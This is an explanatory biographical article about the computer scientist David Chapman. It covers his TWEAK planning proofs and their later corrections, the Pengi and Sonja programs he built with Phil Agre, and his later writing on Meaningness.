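# David Chapman: from AI research at MIT to Meaningness and Better without AI

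## Who is David Chapman, and what did he prove about AI planning?

David Chapman, born in 1961, is a computer scientist and writer. At the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1980s, he produced an influential mathematical analysis of planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal before carrying any of them out. He later wrote long web books on meaning and on the limits of rationality, and in 2023 he published *Better without AI*, which argues that society should do without the technology.

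By Chapman's own account, his first degree was in mathematics, and he has also studied cognitive science, biochemistry, Old English and Ancient Greek literature. He submitted his master's thesis at MIT in January 1985. His doctoral thesis, *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (1990), describes Sonja, a program that uses instructions while acting on what it sees. In the early 1990s he worked with Rosenschein, Burns and colleagues on *Acting to Gain Information* (1993), a project that the Palo Alto firm Teleos Research carried out for NASA. He then founded, ran and sold a biotech informatics company before he began writing his web books, of which *Meaningness* is the main one.

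Chapman first became known in AI through his master's thesis. MIT issued a revised version as a technical report in November 1985, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published an article under the same title in 1987. The anthology *Readings in Planning* (1990) included the paper among its formal models of planning systems.

### Planning in the early 1980s

A planner of that period took as input a description of the world at the start, a goal, and a list of available actions. Researchers wanted planners to be domain-independent, meaning that the same program should work for stacking blocks or running errands with only the inputs changed. Nearly all planners took their representation of actions from STRIPS, a 1971 program by Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can be performed, and postconditions, which are true afterwards. Anything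 not listed in the postconditions stays the same.

Planning gets harder when there are several goals, because a step toward one can undo another. The standard example uses three blocks. Block c sits on block a, while a and b stand on the table. The goals are to get a on b and b on c, moving one block at a time and only when nothing is on top of it. If you start by putting b on c, a is stuck under both of them. If you instead clear c away and put a on b, b cannot move because a is on top of it.

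People call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, whose 1973 planner HACKER could not solve it without what Sussman called a hack. HACKER kept all the steps that served one goal together, so it could try the two groups in either order but could not interleave them. In 1975 Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH removed this restriction by leaving the order of the steps open until there was a reason to set it. This is nonlinear planning, which later authors mostly call partial-order planning.

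Chapman (1985) explains in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* that he wanted a planner to run alongside a learning program. He heard that NOAH was the state of the art and decided to copy it exactly, since he "had no interest in the matter". After reading Sacerdoti four times and writing three misconceived implementations, he had a planner that worked, but he did not know why. This was a problem because another program would depend on it.

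He attributed the difficulty to a difference in style. He wrote that AI research can be "neat" or "scruffy". Scruffy work is heuristic, only half understood, and hard for other people to reproduce, while neat work has exact definitions and proofs. He saw value in scruffy work, since anyone at the frontier who waits for full understanding will never start. But he thought the two should alternate, and planning had gone a decade without a neat phase.

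### How TWEAK works

TWEAK, the planner in the thesis, is a running program that reconstructs the earlier nonlinear planners in simplified form. Its plans consist of steps with preconditions and postconditions, which are simple statements such as "a is on b" or "b is not clear". A plan can be incomplete in two ways. The order of its steps may be partly open, and a step may contain a variable, as in "put a on x", where x stands for an object TWEAK has yet to choose. TWEAK fills in the plan by adding constraints one at a time. A constraint may put one step before another, or state that x is the same thing as c or is not the same thing as y.

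TWEAK starts with an empty plan and picks a condition that the plan must achieve but does not yet achieve, either part of the final goal or a precondition of a step already in the plan. It changes the plan to achieve that condition, then repeats the process until the plan achieves every required condition. When a new constraint contradicts an old one, TWEAK backtracks to a choice responsible for the failure and tries an alternative.

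The hard part is telling what an incomplete plan achieves. Each such plan stands for all its completions, the fully ordered and fully specified plans that fit its constraints. Ten unordered steps already have more than three and a half million orderings. Chapman called a statement necessarily true at some point in the plan if it is true there in every completion, and possibly true if it is true there in at least one. Going through the completions one by one would take far too long, so he looked for a test that avoids it. The result is the modal truth criterion ("modal" because it deals in necessity and possibility). A statement p is necessarily true at a point s if and only if two conditions hold:

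1. At s, or at some point that necessarily comes before s, p is necessarily asserted. This point is the *establisher*. It may be the initial situation or the result of a step.
2. Take any step that might come before s and might make p false. Some other step necessarily falls between that step and s, and it makes p true again in every case where the first one made it false. The threatening step is a *clobberer* if nothing rescues p from it, and the rescuing step is a *white knight*.

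The criterion fails without white knights. For example, a plan might switch on the hall lamp, then switch off lamp x, then switch on lamp x, with x still undecided. If x is the hall lamp, the third step turns it back on. If x is another lamp, the plan never switches the hall lamp off. The hall lamp ends up on either way, although no single step guarantees that. Chapman's own example has the same structure.

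Checking the criterion means looking at combinations of an establisher, a clobberer and a white knight. A plan with n steps has roughly n³ such combinations, so the time needed grows polynomially with the length of the plan, even though the number of completions grows exponentially.

TWEAK also uses the criterion to decide how to change a plan. To make p true where the plan needs it, the program either relies on something that already asserts p or adds a new step that does. It then deals with each threatening step by moving it after the point where the plan needs p, which Chapman called promotion, by constraining the variables so that the threat concerns some other object, or by supplying a white knight. Because the criterion's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, these moves cover every way of achieving a goal except deleting steps, which Chapman argued a planner never has to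 do.

### The three blocks again

Two actions are enough for the Sussman anomaly. "Put x on y" requires that x and y both be clear. Afterwards x is on y, y is no longer clear, and whatever x stood on before is clear. "Move x to the table" requires only that x be clear, and it clears whatever x stood on. Chapman's worked example then runs as follows:

1. TWEAK adds one step for each goal, "put a on b" and "put b on c", and leaves their order open.
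2. "Put b on c" needs b to be clear. It is clear at the start, but "put a on b" might come first and cover it. Promotion fixes this: "put a on b" must come after "put b on c".
3. "Put a on b" needs a to be clear, and c is sitting on it. TWEAK adds the step "move c to the table".
4. That new step needs c to be clear, and "put b on c" might come first and cover it. Promotion again: "put b on c" must come after "move c to the table".

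The constraints now allow only one order: move c to the table, then b onto c, then a onto b. The first and last steps serve the goal of getting a onto b, and the middle step serves the goal of getting b onto c. HACKER's grouping of steps by goal ruled out this order.

The example makes the program look better than it is, since Chapman assumed it always chooses correctly. The real TWEAK searches breadth-first, trying all the shorter sequences of changes before any longer one, and he conceded that this is "certainly too expensive for general use".

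### What he proved, and on what conditions

The central theorem is that TWEAK is correct and complete. Any plan it returns solves the problem, and if it reports failure or runs forever, no solution exists. The guarantee is less useful when the program runs forever, because someone watching it cannot tell an endless search from a long one.

Chapman proved that planning is undecidable, at least for problems in TWEAK's full language, meaning that no planner can always stop with a correct answer. He showed how to write any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) as a planning problem. Each rule of the machine becomes an action, and the goal is for the machine to halt. A plan exists exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts.

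Chapman pointed out that this result is weaker than it sounds. Describing an endless tape takes infinitely many facts, so the proof requires an infinite initial situation, which no practical problem has. He left open whether planning becomes decidable when the initial situation is finite. *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) showed that it depends on the language used to describe the problem. If the language can name infinitely many objects, planning is still undecidable, unless no action ever makes a fact false or requires one to be false. If there are finitely many objects and no function symbols (devices for building new names out of old ones), as with any fixed set of blocks, an algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists. In the worst case, though, this can take an amount of memory that grows exponentially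 with the size of the problem.

Chapman proved a second undecidability theorem, for planning with finite initial situations and actions whose effects depend on the situation in which they occur. *When is Planning Decidable?*, by Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, traced the undecidability to the proof's use of two counters that can grow without limit. The conditional effects do not matter, although some readers took the theorem to mean that they make planning undecidable.

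His intractability theorem is more relevant to practical planning. TWEAK's actions always have the same effects, all of which must be listed as postconditions. Suppose block d has room for two blocks on top, and a plan contains three unordered steps that each put a block there. Each step requires at least one free space. No single step destroys that precondition for another, so the criterion passes the plan, but the last step will fail because the other two have together filled d. Chapman proved that once actions can have conditional effects, which depend on the situation, or side effects that follow by deduction, it is NP-hard to check whether a statement is necessarily true in a nonlinear plan. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. The proof turns a logical formula into a plan whose orderings correspond to ways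 of assigning true and false to the formula's variables. Checking what the plan always brings about then amounts to checking whether the formula is always true.

### "Almost useless", and a radical suggestion

Chapman wrote that the restrictions that made the proofs possible "make TWEAK almost useless as a real-world planner". It could barely represent a world of identical cubes, and it could not represent HACKER's blocks, which came in different sizes. He thought this reflected the state of the art more than any fault specific to TWEAK, because he had concluded that all the domain-independent planners that handled several goals worked in substantially the same way.

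Chapman saw three ways forward. Researchers could hope that the hard cases would not come up in practice, which he doubted. They could accept planners that sometimes produce faulty plans, or they could give up on full generality. He was working on the third option himself, with a library of patterns that recur across many domains, each with its own efficient truth criterion. One such pattern was a resource that some actions use up and others replenish. He guessed that a few dozen patterns might cover most of the interesting domains.

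He also promised that the report's conclusion would contain "a radical suggestion". He didn't identify it in the single-page conclusion, but two of the remarks there fit. In one, he questioned whether people plan like this at all, writing that anecdotal evidence suggests humans improvise by doing something easy and debugging it when it fails. The other is a slogan, "'planning' means 'computation'". Since any computation can be presented as a planning problem, he thought it made no more sense to speak of "the planning problem" than of "the computation problem".

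The undecidability theorems support the slogan, but Chapman had much less support for the remark about improvisation, which he presented as something he wondered about. He soon took the idea further. In a later article, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, he wrote that he realized in 1985 that activity does not need plans, an idea he went on to develop with his fellow student Phil Agre.

### Corrections, and what became of partial-order planning

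One of the 1985 claims turned out to be false. Chapman stated his criterion for necessary truth and added that the criterion for possible truth is exactly analogous, with "necessary" and "possible" switched throughout. Nau showed in *On the Nature of Modal Truth in Plans* that the switched version fails, and Kambhampati and Nau (1996) gave a fuller account with a simple counterexample in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*. Blocks A and B both start on the table. A plan has two unordered steps, one that puts A on B and one that takes A off B and returns it to the table. By the switched criterion, A could end up on B, because the step that puts it there might come last. But then the step that takes A off B would have to come first, when A is not on B, so it could not be carried out. Chapman's proof overlooked completions that can't be executed. Checking possible truth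 correctly is NP-hard, whereas he had thought it took polynomial time. The error does not affect the criterion for necessary truth or TWEAK, which depends on it.

Kambhampati and Nau also objected to a conclusion that Chapman and others had drawn from the intractability theorem, that partial-order planning would not scale to more realistic actions. A planner needs only one completion of its plan that works, and doesn't have to know what every completion achieves. It can pick a completion at random, test it in polynomial time, and keep refining the plan if the test fails. UCPOP, a planner from the early 1990s, handles conditional effects and takes only polynomial time for each round. The number of rounds can still be enormous, so this does not make planning easy. But it shows that the theorem is about how hard it is to check a partly ordered plan, which is a separate question from how hard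 it is to find a plan. Erol and colleagues found that allowing conditional effects made no difference to the worst-case complexity of deciding whether a plan exists.

Chapman also believed, but could not prove, that nonlinear planning could be exponentially more efficient than linear planning. *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning* (1994) partly supported this. It compared two closely related planners and found that the partial-order planner's search space was never larger than the total-order planner's, but whether that made it faster depended heavily on the search strategy and heuristics.

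Even so, according to *VHPOP* (Younes and Simmons, 2011), much of the research on domain-independent planning in the first half of the 1990s focused on partial-order planners. The field then moved to planners that treat the task as constraint satisfaction, or that search directly through states of the world using a good estimate of the distance to the goal. Borrowing those estimates later made partial-order planners competitive again, including the VHPOP planner at an international planning competition.

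Partial-order methods still underlie many hierarchical planners and some planners that handle time. In *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning*, Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026) describe a more modest use of partly ordered plans. A fast heuristic planner first produces an ordinary sequence of steps, and a second program then removes the ordering constraints the plan doesn't need, giving whoever executes it more freedom. The researchers compared several ways of doing this on 3,345 plans from 46 competition domains. Kambhampati and Nau had already noted that Chapman's criterion for necessary truth suits this job, since a program can remove one ordering constraint, use the criterion to check in polynomial time that the plan still works, and repeat.

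## What did he and Phil Agre build instead of planners?

Phil Agre had become dissatisfied with what his AI classes taught about action. From about 1985, he and Chapman argued that people improvise most of what they do. Someone making breakfast or driving to work usually keeps deciding what to do based on what is in front of them, rather than following steps settled in advance. This is situated activity, in which an agent guides its actions from moment to moment by what it perceives, without a stored plan or a full model of the world.

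Chapman and Agre each credited the other. In his doctoral thesis, Chapman wrote that "most of the central insights are due to Agre". In his own thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988), Agre thanked Chapman for "a million hours" of listening to half-formed ideas. Agre had been despairing of turning the second round of those ideas into a program when Chapman "saved my life by writing Pengi". So Agre developed most of the theory, and Chapman programmed Pengi. The later programs Blockhead and Sonja were Chapman's own.

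### What plans are for

Agre traced AI's idea of a plan to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, who held that a plan is essentially the same as a computer program. On that view, activity is orderly because the agent is carrying out a representation of it. Agre thought that much of the order in daily life does not come from carrying out a plan.

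Chapman's favorite illustration was a stack of mismatched bowls in a graduate student kitchen. People take a bowl they like from near the top, wash it, and put it back on top because that is easiest. Over a few weeks the good bowls collect at the top and the others sink. Nobody decided to sort them, and the residents may never notice it happening. Agre and Chapman called a regular, practiced pattern of interaction with the world a routine, and they looked for routines by closely watching what people do. They took this habit from ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies recordings of ordinary conversation and work in minute detail.

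In *What are plans for?* (1988), Agre and Chapman agreed that people use plans and contrasted two views of how. In the first, a plan is a program that a clever planner writes and a simple executive performs. They had four objections to this view. Constructing such plans takes too much computation, as Chapman's theorems about planning suggested. The world changes in ways the planner didn't foresee. The plan has to spell out a great deal of detail because the executive can't fill in any of it. The executive also has to work out which real objects the plan's symbols stand for, which would be simple only if every object carried a bar code.

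Agre and Chapman themselves saw a plan as more like instructions from one person to another. They gave three people who didn't know the area one-sentence directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away, and all three arrived. The directions left out a fence the walkers had to go around and named a street that had no sign at that corner. They also said to go up "the hill", which was clear enough because the walkers could see only one hill from where they would be standing. The walkers filled in the rest from what they saw and what they already knew about streets.

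Three walkers on one route are an illustration, hardly an experiment, but they support the modest claim that a plan can leave out most of an activity if the person using it is competent. Agre and Chapman went further and doubted that people have any general faculty for constructing plans. They hypothesized that the ability to make plans grows out of using language while doing things together, but the directions don't test this.

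### Pengi

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays a video game without making plans. In the game, Pengo, the player steers a penguin around a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it and kill it if they reach it. Either side can kick a block, which slides until it hits something and kills any bee or penguin in its way. The bees move partly at random, so a long plan would soon be out of date.

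Pengi has two main parts, a central system that chooses the action and a simulated visual system. The central system is a network of logic gates with no memory. At each tick of the game, it receives a set of true-or-false values from the visual system and outputs a direction to move and whether to kick. The visual system is based on a theory by the vision researcher Shimon Ullman, who proposed that people answer questions about a scene with visual routines, short series of basic operations such as moving a marker across an image. A marker works like a finger kept on a spot. Pengi's visual system can place a few markers, keep them on moving objects, and compare the distances between them. Whatever Pengi retains from one tick to the next is in the visual system.

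The markers let Pengi use what Agre and Chapman called deictic representation. Agre originally called it "indexical-functional representation", and Chapman suggested "deictic", a term from linguistics for words like "this" and "now", whose meaning depends on the occasion. Pengi represents "the bee I am chasing", which may be one bee now and another a few seconds later, whereas a conventional program would give each bee a fixed name, such as "bee 34".

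This saves a lot of computation. A conventional rule would cover all bees and all blocks, and the program would have to work out which bee and block to apply it to. Pengi needs only one piece of circuitry, which responds to whatever the marker is on. Chapman makes the same point in his thesis with the example of getting out of the way of a car. You need to know that a car is coming at you and from where, but not which car it is. The method is weaker when two things look alike and the difference between them matters. Chapman thought such cases were rare and conceded that they need something more complicated.

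In a simple case, a block lies directly between the penguin and a bee. If the penguin is closer to the block than the bee is, Pengi sends the penguin to kick the block. If the bee is closer, the penguin has to get out of the way.

Suppose no block is in line with the bee, but the penguin could kick one block to the right so that it hits a second block and stops directly above the bee. A planner might produce four steps: go to the left of the block, kick it, go around to the top of it, and kick it down at the bee. Pengi often does the same four things. Its visual routines look for this arrangement of blocks, and when they find it, Pengi sends the penguin to make the first kick. That kick puts a block in line with the bee, and Pengi has a response to that arrangement too. If the bee has wandered off in the meantime, the second arrangement never appears, and Pengi does something else without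 having to repair a plan.

Pengi does anticipate, and Chapman objected when people called it merely reactive. But he and Agre did much of the looking ahead themselves when they decided which arrangements were worth detecting. They began the design by imagining common patterns of play. Some useful combinations turned up that they had not foreseen, and Pengi also did silly things in situations they had not yet wired it for.

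In 1988 Agre and Chapman wrote that Pengi played "a pretty decent game". Much later, in *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, Chapman told the podcaster Brian Marick that Pengi could track more moving objects than a person can, but that overall it was much worse than a reasonably competent human player. He and Agre had expected to add many more routines, but Agre had a thesis to finish and Chapman wanted to take the research in a somewhat different direction.

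### Ginsberg's objection

The best-known attack came from the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989). His main target was Marcel Schoppers's idea of a universal plan, which specifies in advance what to do in every possible situation, so that the agent only has to look up its current situation in a table. Ginsberg argued that the table must, in general, grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. He concluded that an agent has to do some reasoning after it observes its situation and before it acts.

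Ten sensors that report only yes or no can be in 1,024 different states, and a hundred can be in about 10³⁰. Replacing the table with a circuit doesn't help in general. There are far more possible tables than small circuits, so most tables need a circuit whose size is exponential in the number of sensors. Ginsberg counted Pengi as an approximate universal plan, one that gives the right action in many situations but not all. He also suggested stacking labeled blocks to spell "fruitcake" as a problem that would be hard for such systems.

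In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman replied that the argument applies to arbitrary functions, whereas useful tasks have structure that a designer can exploit. The same reasoning would show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels. He added that Pengi's choices depend on more than its current sensor readings, since its markers carry information forward. John Tsotsos had shown that a small amount of such memory can reduce the circuitry needed for some visual tasks from exponential to linear in the number of pixels.

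He then wrote Blockhead, a program with Pengi's architecture, in one day. It solves a more general version of the fruitcake problem by copying whichever stack of blocks is farthest to the right. Chapman showed it working with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, and it acts correctly in all of them. Its central system has 152 gates. The routine goes like this:

1. Blockhead puts a marker on any block and moves it down to the block resting on the table. It then jumps the marker to the right, stack by stack, until there is nothing farther along. The marker is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
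2. It finds another block with the same label and puts a second marker on it.
3. A third marker climbs from there to the top of the pile. If anything is on top of the wanted block, Blockhead moves the topmost block to the table and repeats this step.
4. Once the wanted block is clear, Blockhead moves it to the top of the copy, or to the table if it is the first block. Another marker keeps the place.
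5. The first marker moves up one block. If it is now in empty space, the copy is complete. Otherwise Blockhead returns to step 2.

The circuit can be small because the routine ignores nearly everything. When Blockhead clears a pile, it doesn't matter which blocks are in the way, since they all go on the table. A program that recorded the position of every block would have to distinguish among a vast number of situations that call for the same action.

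This is a good answer to the counting argument. If one small circuit can handle 10⁵⁶ arrangements, the number of arrangements can't by itself show that a task is infeasible. Blockhead is much weaker evidence that small circuits exist for most tasks people care about. Chapman called it a trivial system for a trivial problem. The count of 152 gates also excludes the visual system, which read the labels and positions directly from the program's own data about the blocks.

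More importantly, Chapman had already solved the problem, because he knew that building a tower from the bottom up never requires undoing earlier work. The same routine would solve the three-block puzzle that defeated HACKER, in the same three moves that TWEAK finds, but TWEAK has to work out the order and Blockhead has it built in. Ginsberg's point about thinking still holds for problems that no designer has worked through beforehand. In a short rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguished systems that specify an action for every situation from those that mainly store the results of earlier planning. He thought Chapman's reply implicitly accepted the distinction.

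Chapman thought the best criticisms of Pengi were that it was specific to one domain, did not improve with practice, and could not recognize some kinds of new situation. He also accepted that many tasks require making and using plans, though he didn't yet know how to study them. He rejected the compromise of attaching a conventional planner to a reactive system because he thought it would combine the worst features of both.

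### Sonja

Some critics had suggested that Pengi's approach might suit low-level control but would not extend to cognitive abilities such as language. Chapman wrote his next program, Sonja, partly in response. He did his thesis on Sonja under the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and it came out as a book in 1991.

Sonja plays Amazon, a game Chapman based on the arcade game Gauntlet. The player controls a woman warrior in a dungeon full of monsters, tools and magic amulets. Sonja can play alone or take advice from a person. Chapman and Agre had videotaped people playing arcade games together, and found that players rarely obeyed instructions literally. A player who heard "Turn left!" might first turn right to kill a monster that would otherwise shoot her in the back. Both players would still think she had followed the instruction.

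In the thesis's main example, the screen shows three amulets, two inside a room and one outside it, right next to the warrior. The adviser tells Sonja, "Go in and get the amulet." If the adviser mentioned only "the amulet", Sonja would often take the nearest one. Here it searches the scene for amulets and checks whether each is in a room, which rules out the nearest. It picks the lower of the two inside and heads for the doorway.

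A ghost is in the way, so Sonja kills it before going on. A demon is also blocking the door, and the adviser says, "Use a knife." Knives can open locked doors or kill monsters. Sonja looks for a use that fits the scene, finds no locked door nearby, and throws the knife at the demon. Once the warrior is inside, the adviser says, "No, the other one!", meaning the upper amulet, and Sonja changes course.

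Chapman gave two reasons why choosing the nearest object works surprisingly often. An adviser who means a less obvious object will usually say so, and one amulet in Amazon is as good as another, so a wrong guess does little harm. Pengo would have been a harder test, because the use of an ice block depends on where everything else is. Chapman admitted he had forgotten this when he chose Amazon. Sonja also analyzed almost no grammar, and its range of instructions was "annoyingly limited". Chapman was the only person who had ever advised it, so he found it difficult to judge how well it would work for anyone else.

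Sonja was better than Chapman at fighting many monsters at close quarters, which worried him because it suggested that the simulated visual system was faster than a person's. But it never ran away or dodged fireballs, and it didn't fetch a key when it needed one. When wandering, it kept going until it hit a wall. Sometimes it did things that made no sense, and sometimes it crashed. Chapman had a file of several dozen improvements that would each take him half an hour to a few hours, but he thought he would learn little from making them.

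The part that chose actions had about 7,000 logic gates, and Chapman thought a little work could halve that. It contained 138 "proposers", the components that put forward possible actions. The whole system, including the game and the circuit simulator, was a little over 12,000 lines of code.

Before building it, he expected the machinery for choosing between actions to be much more complex than Pengi's, but most of the added complexity went into perception. Several researchers had been proposing rival schemes for choosing actions since 1985, and he came to think the schemes all worked, because "choosing what to do just isn't difficult" once a system has good access to its surroundings.

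Sonja did not have to deal with the hardest parts of perception. Its visual system took information about objects directly from the game's data, so it never had to pick them out of an image or recognize them. It did have to group pieces of wall into obstacles and work out where the rooms were. Chapman argued that video games are so clean and simple that almost any recognition method would have worked. But he wrote that nobody knew whether visual operations like Sonja's could tolerate noisy images, and that the model's plausibility depended on this. Sonja therefore supports the claim that a fairly simple circuit can choose actions if something else does the seeing, at least in a game like Amazon. Chapman noted that other researchers, including Brooks, had reached the same conclusion about perception and action.

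### WOMBAT

Chapman thought a system that could learn skills from practice might overcome all three limits he had conceded to Ginsberg. He had already tried to build one, WOMBAT, in 1987. It was supposed to learn a game called Robots, in which robots on a 20-by-20 grid march toward the player. The player survives by making them crash into each other, or by teleporting to a random square and hoping it is empty.

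WOMBAT combined two ways of learning. One was a neural network that learned by temporal differences, adjusting each prediction of a game's outcome toward the next prediction. The other searched ahead for a good move, then tried to identify which features of the board the answer depended on, so it could reuse the answer elsewhere.

Neither worked. After an hour on a Connection Machine, a highly parallel computer, the network still played no better than chance. Chapman had not realized how much tuning such networks needed. He also noticed that an earlier program had taken several hundred thousand trials to learn the game from an expert's moves. His own method would probably need at least ten times as many, which meant runs lasting days, and he gave up.

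The second method failed because an answer that is guaranteed correct for one board carries over to hardly any others. Chapman kept finding counterexamples to rules he thought would let him ignore parts of the board. About a year later he convinced himself that almost every square matters, because adding a robot nearly anywhere can change the best move, either by trapping the player or by crashing into another robot. People do learn useful rules of thumb for Robots, as Chapman had, but he could not explain how.

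He concluded that he had formalized the problem before he understood it, the same mistake he saw in planning. Somewhat encouragingly, Whitehead and Ballard had successfully used temporal-difference learning with a visual system inspired by Pengi's. But Chapman's own programs still had only the skills he had wired in by hand.

### How the field received the work

Chapman promoted these ideas at many conferences in the late 1980s. In a 2017 afterword on Meaningness, he recalled that some people understood them but most did not, and that the movement had "fizzled out" within about five years. He blamed personal circumstances more than intellectual flaws. The papers outlasted the movement. By his account they have been cited several thousand times, and Marick found them through books on embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings.

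The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI, gave the Pengi paper its Classic Paper Award in 2006, for the most influential work from its 1987 conference. The Pengi paper shared the award with Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky's *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*. Agre and Chapman had cited that paper in 1988 as an example of "reactive planning", a phrase they called a contradiction in terms.

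Agre (1997) eventually wrote about the experience in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice: Lessons Learned in Trying to Reform AI*, which begins with how every technology fits into a wider network of social settings. He had run into one obstacle to reform while still a student. In his thesis, he complained that arguing against planning was frustrating because people could describe anything as an instance of it. A year after the thesis, Ginsberg classed Pengi as an approximate universal plan.

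## Why did he leave AI, and what did he write about instead?

After his doctorate, Chapman returned to the problem that had made WOMBAT, his attempt at a program that would learn a game by playing it, fail. Such a program rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to learn which differences between situations matter and ignore the rest. Chapman worked on this with Leslie Kaelbling, another AI researcher, and in their 1991 paper, *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, they called it the input generalization problem. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, which are delayed if they come some time after the actions that earned them.

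Their solution, the G algorithm, groups situations using statistics on the rewards the program receives. When rewards within a group differ according to some feature of the situation, G splits the group on that feature and then examines each part in the same way. For example, if a robot's rewards depend on how close it is to a wall but not on the color of the floor, G would divide situations by distance from the wall, not by floor color.

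Chapman and Kaelbling compared G with backpropagation, which trains a neural network by working backward from its errors. In one domain G reliably found the best policy, while backpropagation failed on every run, even though they tried many combinations of settings. They attributed an earlier success with backpropagation to the task being linear, meaning roughly that a program could solve it by adding up weighted inputs. Results from one domain are weak evidence that G is better in general, and neural networks trained by backpropagation later became the usual choice for reinforcement learning. But Chapman and Kaelbling's complaint that backpropagation was unpredictable fits Chapman's experience with WOMBAT.

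He left AI research after the NASA project of the early 1990s. In the 2017 afterword on Meaningness, he said the main reason was "personal circumstance", which he did not describe. His essay "I seem to be a fiction" is the closest thing he has written to an autobiography. It describes how he became a character in *Boomeritis*, Ken Wilber's philosophical novel about AI, and how he and Agre came to accept the critique of AI by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had attacked the field since the 1960s.

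Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the research center Xerox PARC, helped them understand Dreyfus. At PARC, she filmed eminent cognitive scientists swearing at a photocopier whose AI help system was supposed to tell them what to do. She traced the breakdowns to the designers' mistaken assumptions about how people act. Her book on this was the biggest direct influence on Chapman's doctoral work.

Chapman and Agre accepted Dreyfus's critique and then spent the late 1980s trying to reform AI around it, so Dreyfus probably didn't talk Chapman out of the field. But Chapman did become pessimistic about AI itself. In the *Appendix* to Meaningness, a reading list from the 2010s, he wrote that all the known approaches looked like dead ends. If forced to pick one, he thought Douglas Hofstadter's "might be the least unpromising".

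Chapman went into business instead, running a biotech informatics company. He doesn't name it in the short biography on his website, but he says that running it may explain his practical bent and his lack of interest in philosophical theories that need the world to be very different from how it appears.

### The 1986 paper

Chapman later republished *Abstract Reasoning as Emergent from Concrete Activity*, a paper he and Agre had presented in 1986, and added a commentary. On Meaningness he says the paper may be the best overall summary of their joint work, although other researchers seem to have cited it only twice. He had come across a 2015 article on embodied cognition by Daniel Hutto and Patrick McGivern and found it practically identical to what he and Agre had written almost thirty years earlier.

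In the 1986 paper, Chapman and Agre argued that abstract reasoning grows out of concrete activity, or practical dealings with whatever is at hand. They started from the work of Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher whose *Being and Time* describes everyday life as skilled involvement with equipment. An experienced driver doesn't have to think about driving. People stop to make a plan only when they have too much to do or something goes wrong, and they might start to wonder about scheduling in general only if planning fails too. Chapman and Agre thought that children develop in the same order, and that the brain uses the same machinery for concrete activity and abstract reasoning. On this view, reason looks like a general-purpose faculty but is a patchwork of special techniques, most of which people pick up from their culture.

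Much of the evidence came from Chapman's own life. When his planning thesis was ready, he set up an assembly line to mail out about sixty copies. He pulled the backing off an envelope's glue strip, slid a report in, and sealed the flap. The second report stuck to the glue halfway in, and he had to tear it loose. From then on he inserted the report before exposing the glue. A planner like TWEAK would need a precondition that the flap not be sticky. But that precondition isn't strictly true, since a careful or lucky person can manage with a sticky flap, and Chapman didn't know of it until the report got stuck.

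Another anecdote does involve planning. When Chapman came home with a bicycle loaded with groceries, he wanted to pocket his keys so that he could push the bicycle through the door, but he also wanted them out to lock the door behind him. He put them away and took them out again later, and he called taking them out again a white knight, as in his thesis. But he never planned which hand would hold what, because working that out in advance was absurdly difficult and he could feel what was in his hands at any moment.

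The paper is more speculative about how people get from habits to thoughts. Someone vacuuming a dining room may alternate between moving chairs and running the vacuum without noticing the pattern. Once they notice it, they can decide to move all the furniture first. Chapman and Agre called this internalization. They suggested that it eventually lets people rehearse activities in their imagination, by making up perceptions while holding back from moving. They had not built anything that did this, and they admitted they didn't know how it works in general. The anecdotes show that everyday ordering problems can fit TWEAK's format badly, but they are much weaker support for a theory about where all abstract thought comes from.

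Dreyfus was a harsher critic. Chapman and Agre had worked from a photocopy of his unpublished commentary on Heidegger, which Chapman calls the single biggest influence on their work. Dreyfus sent them a kind letter saying that practically everything in the paper was wrong. Chapman found the letter in 2022 and added on Meaningness that it had taken him at least a few years to see that the criticism was "entirely correct". The paper shows where his later thought came from, but he doesn't stand by it as written.

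He did keep Heidegger's view of meaning. According to Meaningness, circumstances in everyday life already have meaning for us as we deal with them. That meaning lies in the interaction, not in the objects alone or in private feelings that people add to them. Chapman credits Ludwig Wittgenstein with reaching the same conclusion independently, and the ethnomethodologists with rediscovering it.

### Eternalism, nihilism and the salt shaker

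Chapman began *Meaningness* around 2001. In *Meaning lost or muddled by metaphysics*, an April 2026 conversation with Andrew Conner, he recalled working out most of the ideas in six months at a kitchen table in Bristol. He started putting the book on the web in about 2010. Chapman thinks *The Beacon of Certainty*, a very difficult treatise by Ju Mipham, a Tibetan philosopher of Nietzsche's generation, contains a simple and correct answer to the problem of nihilism that Nietzsche raised in the West. He meant to write a short, plain explanation of that answer, but the book grew to several hundred thousand words. In the 2010s he estimated that it was "maybe 15% finished", and in 2026 he estimated that he had published 10 percent of it.

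Chapman rejects an assumption he traces to Plato, that real things are perfectly definite. Eternalism applies this assumption to meaning and holds that everything has a definite, fixed meaning. But meanings are nebulous. They change, they have no sharp boundaries, and nobody can define them completely. A person who notices this but keeps Plato's assumption will conclude that there are no real meanings, which is nihilism. Chapman holds that meanings are real even though they are nebulous, and that they are both nebulous and patterned, to different degrees in different cases. He calls recognizing both qualities at once the complete stance. He doesn't intend it as a compromise between eternalism and nihilism, because he thinks both make the mistake of accepting Plato's assumption.

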